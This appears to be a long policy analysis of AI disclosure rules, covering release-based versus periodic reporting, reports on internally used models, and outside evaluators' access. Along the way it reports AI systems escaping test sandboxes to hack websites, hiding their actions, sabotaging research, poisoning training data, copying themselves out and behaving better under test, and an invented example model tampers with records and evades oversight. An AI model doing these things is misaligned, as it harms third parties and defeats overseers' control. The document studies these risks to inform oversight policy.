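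These arguments support earlier testing and better security more directly than earlier publication. A public report on day 90 would not prevent theft, and METR concedes that secrecy about a model gives some protection. METR wants disclosure because developers who announce a model only at release have already exposed the public to risk without its knowledge or consent, and without giving independent experts a chance to examine their precautions. It also argues that people can prepare for a capability they know about. For example, if people know that image generators can produce extremely realistic pictures once the developer removes the safeguards, they can be more suspicious of pictures they see online.

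Events in 2026 support METR's claim that a model can do damage without any customer involvement. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during some cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz writes that they hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only when it reviewed old test runs after similar trouble at OpenAI. The late discovery shows a limit of every disclosure trigger, since a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. Under the new rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, cyber evaluations run by default in an isolated environment with no internet access, and testers should verify the set-up before every run. In a letter of 2 September, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about how often in the past year an internally deployed Anthropic model had acted outside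 its authorised environment.

### What a release deadline does to the work

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, has a more practical objection to tying requirements to releases. In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, an August 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, he accepts that model reports are a natural place to add new requirements, because the industry already writes them. But he argues that companies are in a great hurry to release models, and that releases are already complicated. If a release has to wait for a safety report, managers will press staff to finish the report on time even if its quality suffers, and safety researchers may spend their time inefficiently on a rushed document.

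Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use. On that view, it matters little whether a report is published the day before release or a month after, since staff have been using the model for some time and thieves could already have stolen it. A rule based on release might even do harm by making people think a model is safe until customers get it. Greenblatt expects that even people who know better might start to act as if this were true.

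The third complaint is about models like Model B. Greenblatt thinks transparency about unreleased models is especially important if they are far ahead of the released ones, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. This could happen if companies became more secretive or if AI greatly sped up their research.

Greenblatt's point about rushed work is a plausible prediction, but Greenblatt offers no data on the quality of reports. In the example, the outside evaluator finishes on the day of release, which leaves no time to write up its findings properly. The claim about where most of the risk lies is more contestable. If a model's greatest danger is that it helps thousands of strangers commit cybercrime, they get that help on release day, and a report published a month later comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

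### The same model under other rules

The next table applies four other disclosure triggers to the same events. Each entry is the first day the public could read about a result, assuming every report covers all tests completed by its cut-off date. The quarters end on days 90, 180 and 270, and the developer takes 30 days to prepare each quarterly report. Under the capability rule, the developer has 30 days to report that a model has crossed a threshold.

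| Event | Release | Start of internal use | Every quarter | Capability threshold | 30 days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60, checkpoint test | 140 | 90 | 120 | Not required | 170 |
| Day 100, biology firm's test | 140 | Not covered | 210 | 150, as related evidence | 170 |
| Day 120, test without safeguards | 140 | Not covered | 210 | 150 | 170 |
| Day 135, outside evaluator | 140, if the findings are ready | Not covered | 210 | Not required | 170 |
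| Day 150, Model B enters use | Never | 150 | 210 | Only if it crosses a threshold | Never |
| Day 200, retest | Never | Not covered | 300 | 230, if it crosses a threshold | Never |

**Start of internal use.** This is the only one of these rules that would inform the public by the time staff start relying on a model. It would also cover Model B. But the report would contain little, because the developer does most of its testing on Model A after day 90. A first-day report on Mythos Preview would have missed its skill at cyberattacks, which Anthropic discovered only later. The developer would have to keep updating the report, so the rule would need a second trigger for the updates.

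It is also hard to say when internal use begins. An engineer may try out a checkpoint for an afternoon, and a hundred colleagues may be using it a week later. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Requiring a report on each would produce many reports on models that hardly anyone uses. Greenblatt opposes this trigger for now, arguing that it would make the rush worse, that it would become more complicated as companies changed how they train and deploy models, and that companies would resist publishing information about unannounced products. A more workable trigger, suggested by METR's wording, would be widespread internal use, although METR proposed that as a deadline for testing rather than for publication.

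**A fixed calendar.** Greenblatt prefers quarterly reports. These would include both Model B and the retest on day 200, and a product launch would not set the deadline. The drawback, shown in the middle of the table, is that customers would get Model A on day 140 but wait until day 210 to read about the biology tests, 70 days longer than under the present rule. A calendar therefore works better as an addition to a short release report than as a replacement for it.

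Fixed deadlines can also cause rushed work. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's best performance. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid hurried, lower-quality testing. That deadline was for running new tests. A rule that only required developers to report tests they had already run would put less pressure on testers, though writing the report would still take work.

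Periodic reporting also needs a rule for which companies must report when they aren't releasing a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, has proposed that regulation of frontier AI should depend on features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing power. The proposal is mainly about whom to regulate, but it would suit periodic reporting well. A company that spent enough would have to report every quarter, whether or not it had released a model.

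Under a **capability threshold**, developers report when a model's dangerous capabilities reach a set level, whatever they plan to do with the model. The public doesn't have to sort through many unremarkable results. In the example, though, the report on the day-120 finding is not due until day 150, ten days after release. The public never hears about the tampering on day 60, because the framework has no threshold for tampering.

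The rule also depends on someone recognising that a model has crossed the line. Model A could probably do the dangerous biology on day 90, but nobody knew until staff removed the safeguards on day 120. A developer that tested less would have less to report. Tests can also become too easy to register further gains. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those of earlier models, partly because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements.

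Greenblatt considers current thresholds too coarse for the purpose and doubts that anyone can define good ones in advance. Companies can also change them. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July 2026, and wrote that the latter "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Such a change might be sensible, but a threshold that a company can change without outside agreement is a poor basis for a reporting duty.

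**A deadline after release.** Greenblatt's second choice is to give developers a set period after a release, such as a month, to publish the report. The outside evaluator in the example would then have time to write up its findings, and safety staff could work on the report after the launch. The European code's allowance of up to 15 extra business days is a mild version of this. But people would use Model A for a month without a report. Like the present rule, this one would also fail to cover Model B and the retest.

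### How far behind a periodic report can be

The delay under a calendar rule has two parts. A result first waits for the reporting period to end, and then for the developer to prepare the report. If the period lasts *P* days and preparation takes *q* days, then

- the shortest delay is *q*,
- the longest is *P* + *q*,
- the average is *P*/2 + *q*, if results arrive evenly through the period.

For a quarterly report with 30 days' preparation, the longest delay is 90 + 30 = 120 days and the average is 45 + 30 = 75. Monthly reports with the same preparation time would reduce these figures to 60 and 45. Cutting a day from preparation shortens the average delay by a full day, twice as much as cutting a day from the reporting period.

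Developers test most heavily in the weeks before a release, so results do not arrive evenly. Model A's main tests fall in the first half of a quarter, so most of their delays (110, 90 and 75 days) are longer than the average.

In autumn 2026, Google released several models in less time than the average delay of 75 days. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September. Google released Gemini 4 Neon 49 days later, on 18 November. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, counts it as the company's fourth model in that period. Under a calendar-quarter rule with 30 days' preparation, results from October and November would become public on 30 January 2027, 73 days after Neon's release.

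However, reports go out of date more slowly than new models are released. Neon scored 61 on the index of general ability kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, one point more than the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon. Readers of a thorough report on Carbon would probably still learn a lot about what Neon could do, though less about its safeguards. A rule tying reports to releases would have required several reports in seven weeks, in some cases on models that differed little, and Greenblatt expects people to rush that sort of work.

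The Gemini models also show that "release" can be hard to date. Google announced Argon on 30 September as "rolling out soon" and opened it to everyone on 13 October, in a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Carbon's release is harder to date. In early November, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (Newsroom America, 2026) described it as in "pre-release testing" with the US government and a group of trusted cyber defenders. California's exemption for evaluation would cover the testing but not real defensive work, and the programme could easily involve both.

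Whether a delay of 75 days is acceptable depends mostly on how much models improve in that time. Greenblatt argues that a late report on one model is still useful as evidence about the next if progress is fairly slow and continuous and safety measures have some margin. Precautions should be good enough for any model that the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six. If progress became much faster, no company could keep such a margin, and reports would have to be more frequent. Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles, and a rule that schedules reports by the calendar needs an exception for jumps like that.

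### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic's own rules include such an exception. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed on a set date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The relevant risks are harm from a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting and the automation of research. Any internal model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy qualifies automatically.

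The policy calls for a separate analysis between reports when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also calls for one when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds above, in which case the company has 30 days to publish. In the example, Model A would get an analysis at release if it was a big enough advance. The public would read about Model B by day 180 if the developer made its determination on the day staff started using it. The retest would not be reported until the next periodic report.

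With reports six months apart, the longest delay for an ordinary result is about 210 days and the average is about 120. Anthropic published its latest report on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, using the full 30 days its policy allows. It had introduced the coverage date only that month, so that staff could write a more thorough report without adding recent events at short notice. Mowshowitz comments that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

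Earlier reports took longer. Anthropic published a practice version on 28 October 2025 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*), but the evidence in the main document (Anthropic, 2025) ended on 20 August, 69 days earlier. Outside review can add to the delay. METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on 8 May, more than two months after the report's date. The policy now asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR has also tried using a fixed period, in a pilot study of models used inside four companies from 16 February to 16 March (METR, 2026, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

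Mythos Preview was the first real test of the extra triggers. Anthropic's staff started using it on 24 February 2026, and the company published an update on its risks 42 days later, on 7 April. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* compares these dates with the policy then in force and argues that the company was probably late. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. If that counted as public deployment, which the policy did not define, the analysis was due when they got access.

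The post is less certain about the 30-day rule for internal models. The 30 days started only when Anthropic "determined" that a model was in scope, and the policy set no deadline for deciding, so a company could use a model for months and still be on time. The post's author doubts that the details matter much for the largest risks, except as a sign of whether the company can follow its own checklist. They matter more when drafting a legal duty, because a company with a reason to delay could exploit both gaps. Anthropic's July version still has no definition of public deployment and no deadline for the determination. An easy fix would be to start the 30 days when a certain number of staff have access, which anyone with the company's records could check.

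The reports have nevertheless disclosed information that no law required Anthropic to publish. Mowshowitz was sceptical at first but now thinks they reveal a lot, some of it alarming. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes them as valuable and expresses hope that other companies will follow, but it notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The reports also depend on a policy that Anthropic can rewrite, and the company issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

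### Objections to reporting across a model's life

Whole-lifecycle disclosure would cover training, internal use, release and later testing. The most obvious objection is that it would take too much money and staff time. Developers run many tests, and Anthropic's August report alone is 186 pages long. For companies with more than $500 million in revenue, staff time is probably the bigger problem. Experienced safety researchers' time is scarcer than money, and writing reports leaves them less of it for making models safer.

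Developers could limit the work by describing similar models together, as Anthropic's policy suggests. Google, for example, could have covered its autumn models in one document. Greenblatt would require reports on unreleased models only if they were clearly more capable than the released ones and had been used internally for some minimum time. The company could cover these models in its next quarterly report, and a capability threshold could exempt weaker ones. These limits would exempt most exploratory versions but still cover Model B.

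Companies also worry about revealing their product plans. A report on Model A at day 90 would tell competitors what was coming 50 days before the launch. Greenblatt would allow a delay, which also gives the company time to decide what to disclose. A few months would probably be acceptable unless progress became much faster. Companies could also do what Anthropic did with Model 2, and give test results and a general account of the model's uses under a neutral name. Competitors still learned that Anthropic had something better than its best product, which is a real drawback, but this was also the fact the public had most reason to know.

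Early results can mislead, too. A checkpoint may do badly because its training is incomplete or because testers have not yet found the right tools. A frightening score may come from a faulty test. Publishing each result as it arrived would cause false alarms and false reassurance, and correcting them would take more of the researchers' time. A periodic report reduces the problem because staff have weeks to check a result and can describe it alongside later ones. In the example, the quarterly report on day 120 could explain both the tampering and the change in training that followed. METR similarly compares dangerous capabilities to newly discovered software flaws, which researchers can disclose responsibly without announcing them at once.

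A harder version of this objection is that developers might test less if they had to publish whatever they found. The staff who ran the day-60 test had no obligation to look for tampering, and next time their managers might prefer that they didn't. Changing the date of the report would not solve this. Regulators would have to require developers to run certain tests as well as disclose the results, which none of the three state laws does directly.

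The last objection is that more disclosure could discourage companies from releasing models. A developer might keep its best system for its own staff to avoid scrutiny, and the public would lose both the product and the chance to examine it. If the system was good at AI research, the company could pull far ahead in secret. But this problem is worse under the present laws, because release triggers the main duty to report publicly, so a company can avoid that duty by not releasing. Under a whole-lifecycle rule, the developer in the example would have to report on Model B whether or not it sold the model, so it would gain much less by holding it back. To remove the advantage completely, the rule would also have to treat later tests alike, so that the developer had to report a retest of Model B on day 200 on the same terms as the retest of Model A.

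## What should be disclosed about models used inside the company?

Employees at an AI company usually work with its newest model for weeks or months before customers can buy it. During that time the model may write the company's code, run its experiments and help train its successor. California and New York require confidential summaries of the risks but let the developer decide most of what goes in them. Two proposals from 2026 describe what a fuller account should contain. Charnock and colleagues list questions for developers to answer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how a developer should argue that a model is safe for staff to use. The proposals cover many of the same topics but differ on which models to include and how much to make public.

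### How developers use unreleased models

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic writes that the model seemed so reliable that staff used it broadly, often with more access and less human interaction than they had given earlier models. It rarely failed, but when it did, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases earlier versions seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic also found problems in its own safety processes after staff had begun using the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company estimated an average fourfold gain in staff productivity.

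OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained to work on one task for a very long time. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that staff had used it for open-ended work, including mathematics that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem. The model's persistence also gave it more chances to do things users did not want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's training and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A report containing only the original test results would have left out these failures, so reports on internal models should also cover how they behave in real work.

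Outsiders see little of models used only inside a company, because a model that is never released may never get the outside testing and public scrutiny that come with a launch. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. They think such periods have since become shorter, but their evidence is weak because their figure of three weeks for GPT-5 is how long METR had access, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep quiet about a model that speeds up AI research, since selling it would help their competitors do the same research.

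### Which models count

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning work that shapes the company's research, development or core infrastructure. Examples include writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. Earlier researchers usually included only systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues reject that restriction and include models that customers can also use, because a public model with access to training code could damage that code too.

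The guide by Delaney and colleagues instead covers a system if it is riskier than anything the developer has released. It may be riskier because it is more capable, has weaker safeguards, or has learned to reason in a form that people cannot read. A released model can count if staff use a version with greater abilities, wider access or fewer filters, but adding one new tool would not normally be enough.

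| Model and use | Exclusive access | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, unreleased model writes training code | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Released model, in the customers' version, generates training data | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Stronger, unreleased model only drafts marketing emails | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Safety researchers use a released model with its filters removed | Covered | Covered | Covered |

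The second case is the most important difference because a company could automate much of its research with a model it also sells and, under the guide, have nothing to report beyond the legal minimum. The broader definition is better for tracking how much AI research has been automated. But it also covers far more models, and some of Charnock and colleagues' own questions don't suit it. For example, they ask how internally deployed models differ from public ones, which makes little sense when they are the same model.

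### Four groups of questions

Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations (safeguards) and governance.

On **capabilities**, a developer would explain how an internal model relates to the ones it sells, for example whether it is a fine-tuned version of one. Outsiders could then infer what safety training it probably had and trace a fault from one generation to the next. The developer would also give scores on a few public tests of research and engineering skill, describe any large improvement in an area such as hacking, and report what share of its internal computing goes to running these models. A growing share could mean AI is doing more of the research.

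Competitors might learn about a new training run from these answers, or speed up their own research in response. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let developers tell auditors and regulators about a model's family first and the public after a short delay. Developers could publish computing figures in a general form, or keep them confidential if publishing them might intensify a race. They would report test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner, to limit the work. These scores look like the weakest item on the list, because a test that every new model passes cannot show a jump in ability, and Charnock and colleagues concede that their two suggested tests, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be close to their ceiling for the best models.

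The questions about usage are more revealing. Developers would list the kinds of tasks their models do and how long the models typically work without human steering, from seconds to days. They would also report what share of changes to the training pipeline (the code and data that produce the next model) a human expert reviews, and how. If a model introduces a flaw into the pipeline and nobody notices, the next model may inherit it.

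Developers may not want to reveal how they work, or to admit that a model runs for days with little oversight. On the first worry, Charnock and colleagues point out that general descriptions would add little to what companies already publish. OpenAI, for example, has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Charnock and colleagues are less convincing on the second worry. A confidential report protects a company's reputation with the public but not with the regulator, and they argue that developers benefit anyway from finding bad practices early. That is a good reason for a company to examine its practices, but it could do so without telling anyone. A better argument for disclosure is that people outside the company bear part of the risk.

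Developers would describe their **safeguards** on internal use, how they had tried to defeat them, and how the model scored on tests of misaligned behaviour. Outside experts can find weaknesses that the company missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But thieves or a misaligned model could use a published list of such weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have developers publicly describe training methods meant to shape a model's behaviour, but share details of the systems that catch violations only with trusted outsiders.

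**Governance** covers which uses the company forbids, who has access, how employees can report problems, which behaviours would worry the company and what it would do about them. This information would help outsiders judge how few people control a very capable system. Some worry that companies will examine themselves less if they have to publish the results. Charnock and colleagues reply that outside reviewers can promise confidentiality, which may make companies more open.

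Another objection is that a company could use a competitor's weaker rules to justify its own. The paper doesn't specifically address this, although it predicts elsewhere that companies will want to look better than their competitors. It gives no evidence on which effect would be stronger.

For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four disclosures:

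1. the worrying behaviours that the company monitors, and its planned responses;
2. the broad differences in capability between internal and public models;
3. the safeguards on internal models;
4. the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews, and the method of review.

The shortlist leaves out what tasks the models do and how long they work alone. Both seem at least as useful as the second item, and a company could state each in one sentence.

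They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, because the section might cover only the internal work that went into the released model. A company would issue a new report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of models changed significantly. They leave the definition of a significant change to future work.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that using the model internally is acceptably safe. The argument has to address two threats. A model might do harm on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor might misuse, alter or steal it. For each threat, the developer considers three factors:

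| | Means: could they do it? | Motive: would they? | Opportunity: would they get the chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model** | Skill at research, hacking and hiding its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved; cheating in training; incidents in real work | Its permissions; human oversight; results of attempts to defeat the controls |
| **An insider** | Extra help the model gives with weapons or cyberattacks, compared with public models | Staff vetting; past security violations | Who has access; logging; protection against theft |

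Serious harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so in principle a developer could argue that a model is safe by showing that it lacks one of them. The guide recommends evidence on all three in case one argument fails. The argument that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity needs repeated testing, because controls can fail in unexpected ways. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run. Developers would then depend increasingly on evidence that is hard to check, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test.

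Under the guide, developers need to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. This standard makes sense when an insider wants weapons advice that a public chatbot would also give. It is less helpful for sabotage, because an ordinary customer's chatbot has no access to the developer's training code. The standard also becomes easier to meet whenever any company releases a more dangerous model.

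If a change seriously undermines the existing safety case, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator a comprehensive update. After a smaller change, it has the same 14 days to send an update on the affected factors. Otherwise, it reports every three months and can largely repeat its previous report. If the 14 days had started when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, on 24 February, a report would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. Charnock and colleagues would also require a report after such a change, but they specify no number of days. Their 90-day limit would have run until 25 May.

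Delaney and colleagues designed the guide so that one report could serve California, New York and the European Union. The guide's three-month schedule follows the two state laws. The European code's definition of "use" covers a developer's own use of its models. The code also requires signatories to assess whether a model can automate AI research, and to protect against insiders and against models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems.

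The guide's recommendations don't fully match the legal requirements. The state laws apply to models above a computing threshold, so a developer may have to send California a brief report on a model that the guide would exempt. Delaney and colleagues also admit that Europe's rules apply less clearly to internal use. Much of what they recommend goes beyond all three regimes, so a developer could leave it out and still comply with the law.

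### What the public should see

Charnock and colleagues would give the public at least a general answer in all four groups, redacting it where even that is too sensitive. Delaney and colleagues would publish a summary of the evidence about the model's own behaviour but put the evidence about insiders in a confidential annex. A dishonest employee could exploit a description of the company's vetting and access rules, and companies rarely publish security test results for the same reason.

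The proposals conflict most directly over access. Charnock and colleagues' example disclosures include the approximate number and seniority of employees who can use a model, while the guide would put such counts in the annex. Publishing a rough total seems reasonable. Knowing that about 900 people can use a model would hardly help a thief, but the public would learn how widely the company shares control of it. The criteria for flagging a suspicious employee should stay in the annex.

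### A sample report

The table shows how a developer might combine the two proposals for Model B, which staff started using on day 150 and the developer never released. The report is due on day 164. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Subject | Public version | Added for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to released models | Successor to Model A, with more training on long coding tasks | Amount of extra training |
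| Use | Writes code, runs experiments and generates training data; 20,000 tasks so far, typically four hours each without human steering | Which training systems it can change |
| Review | Human experts review 40% of its changes to training code; another AI model reviews the rest | Faults found by each method |
| Model: means | Completes 70% of the company's research test; Model A completes 45% | Methods and full scores |
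| Model: motive | Tampered with records in 6 of 1,000 tests in which it seemed to be unobserved; staff found 2 cases in real work | Records of all 8 cases |
| Model: opportunity | Cannot change its own permissions; evaded oversight in 2 of 50 staged attempts | How those attempts succeeded |
| Insiders | About 900 employees have access | Annex on vetting, access rules and violations |
| Strongest counterargument | It may have recognised the tests and behaved better than usual | Evidence of how often it did so |
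| Decision | Staff may continue using it, but a person must approve any change to safety tests | Conditions for suspending access |

Even the public column would let readers ask useful questions. The model tampered in 0.6% of the tests. At that rate, 20,000 real tasks would produce about 120 cases, but staff found only two. Most ordinary tasks are probably less likely to lead to tampering than a test designed to provoke it, which could explain the whole difference. The developer's oversight might also be missing cases. A regulator who saw both figures could ask how many of the real tasks staff had checked, but one who saw only one of them would not know to ask.

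Readers would also learn that 60% of the changes Model B makes to training code get no review from a human expert. The review by another AI model may be good, but the public version gives no evidence of that. The regulator could compare the faults that human experts and the AI reviewer found.

### What companies publish now

OpenAI has introduced a formal review of models before its staff use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the process in detail.

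OpenAI keeps a new model in an isolated environment during research. Once staff use it for real work, it can access the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI considers a major change in risk. Before staff use the model, the company tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. An internal safety group may check the decision to let staff use the model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight.

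OpenAI tightened its rules after an incident in July, when models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI published an account of the incident in August.

The public can now read about OpenAI's internal review process. But OpenAI publishes a model's capability and safety results in a system card when it releases the model externally, so a model that passes the review and is never released would not get one this way. Under a separate policy, OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the internal safety group settles disagreements. Outsiders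 may therefore learn about a model involved in an incident, but not why OpenAI let its staff use a model that had none.

OpenAI has also endorsed something close to the guide's safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This requirement would start earlier than the guide's, which begins with internal use. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. Outsiders are also getting more access, as four groups begin on-site work under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

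Anthropic has published more about particular internal models. Besides the system card for Mythos Preview, it issued a separate report on the risk that the model would act against the company's intentions. The report covers six main routes to harm, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, poisoned training data for future models and unauthorised copies of the model running inside or outside the company. These routes closely match the guide's first threat. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go further than current industry practice.

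A series of reports lets readers see when a company changes its mind about risk. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its estimate for its models to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

Anthropic's claim about how AI affects the company's own research is harder for readers to check. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend would predict. Anthropic attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI-accelerated research, but it was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. One indicator in the guide would help test the claim by comparing the computing power spent on experiments that AI models designed and coded with the computing power spent on those that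 people designed and coded.

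## What should be disclosed about tests by outside evaluators?

Readers who know only that an outside evaluator tested a model have little basis for judging the test. The evaluator may have had months with a version without safeguards or a few days with the finished product, and the developer may have been able to stop the evaluator from publishing its findings. The three American state laws require only a summary of the "extent" of outside involvement. Readers need roughly the details that California's legislators dropped from their July 2025 draft, such as an evaluator's time, access and freedom to speak. Some developers and evaluators now publish these details voluntarily.

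### What the evaluator agrees to do

An outside test starts with an agreement on the work, its confidentiality and payment. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company describes three kinds of work, and "external testing" in a model report could refer to any of them:

- **Independent evaluation.** The outside team uses its own methods to answer a question, such as how well the model can hack.
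- **Methodology review.** Outsiders check the developer's tests without repeating them. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, when it wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a criminal trained it further. OpenAI ran the experiments itself because few outsiders have the equipment. It later published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted, and its reasons for rejecting others.
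- **Expert probing.** Specialists try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only version, and they scored how much it helped with biological scenarios of their own.

A model report should state what kind of work outside evaluators did. A reviewer who approves of a method has not confirmed the result, and experts' survey answers depend on what they thought to try.

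The developer should also disclose who paid for the evaluation. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline it. The compensation does not depend on the result. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped Anthropic develop its virology tasks, asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others and discloses which arrangement applied.

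Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access to its next model, and some may have financial ties larger than a fee for testing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and is one of the four groups starting on-site work at OpenAI. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

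Some critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator can answer both suspicions by publishing its funding and other interests.

### Access, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a separate paper from the one on internal deployment, examine what evaluators get to work with. They distinguish several degrees of access to the model:

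- **None before release.** Evaluators test the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, and limits on customers' use may leave too few results for reliable statistics. By the time evaluators find a danger, the public already has the model.
- **Black-box access.** Evaluators send the model requests and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning.
- **Grey-box access.** Evaluators also see some internal data, such as how probable each possible next word was.
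- **White-box access.** Evaluators can examine all of the model's internal activity and train it further.

More access helps evaluators work out why a model failed a test. If they can read its reasoning, they can better tell whether it lacked the ability, refused or underperformed on purpose. Seeing the probabilities it assigns to words can make scores less noisy. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators also need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, because some models can detect when they are being tested and behave better.

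Evaluators may also receive information about the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. This helps them find gaps in the developer's work, but they often cannot verify what the developer tells them.

The time outside evaluators get for testing ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. By UK AISI's estimates, that is enough time for automated tests but far too short for full red teaming.

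An evaluator with time for fewer runs is more likely to miss rare dangerous behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing nothing dangerous in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 200, an evaluator with time for 100 runs has a 61% chance of missing the behaviour, and one with time for 600 runs has a 5% chance. If neither saw it, both could truthfully report that they had seen no dangerous behaviour.

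A short test can therefore provide strong evidence of danger, but usually only weak evidence of safety. But Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with little time may also overestimate a danger, because they cannot rerun a test that gave an odd result.

One proposal defines three access levels, matched to phrases in the EU's Code of Practice. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, but it doesn't explain what each would involve.

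| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Matching phrase in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| **AL2** | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | State of the art |
| **AL3** | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative |

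The match with the code is the researchers' own interpretation. Under it, a developer could give evaluators the lowest level of access to a much more capable model and still call that best practice. The labels would make reports easier to compare, but one label can cover very different tests. Black-box access can mean access to only the product with its safeguards on, or to a helpful-only version with all its reasoning visible.

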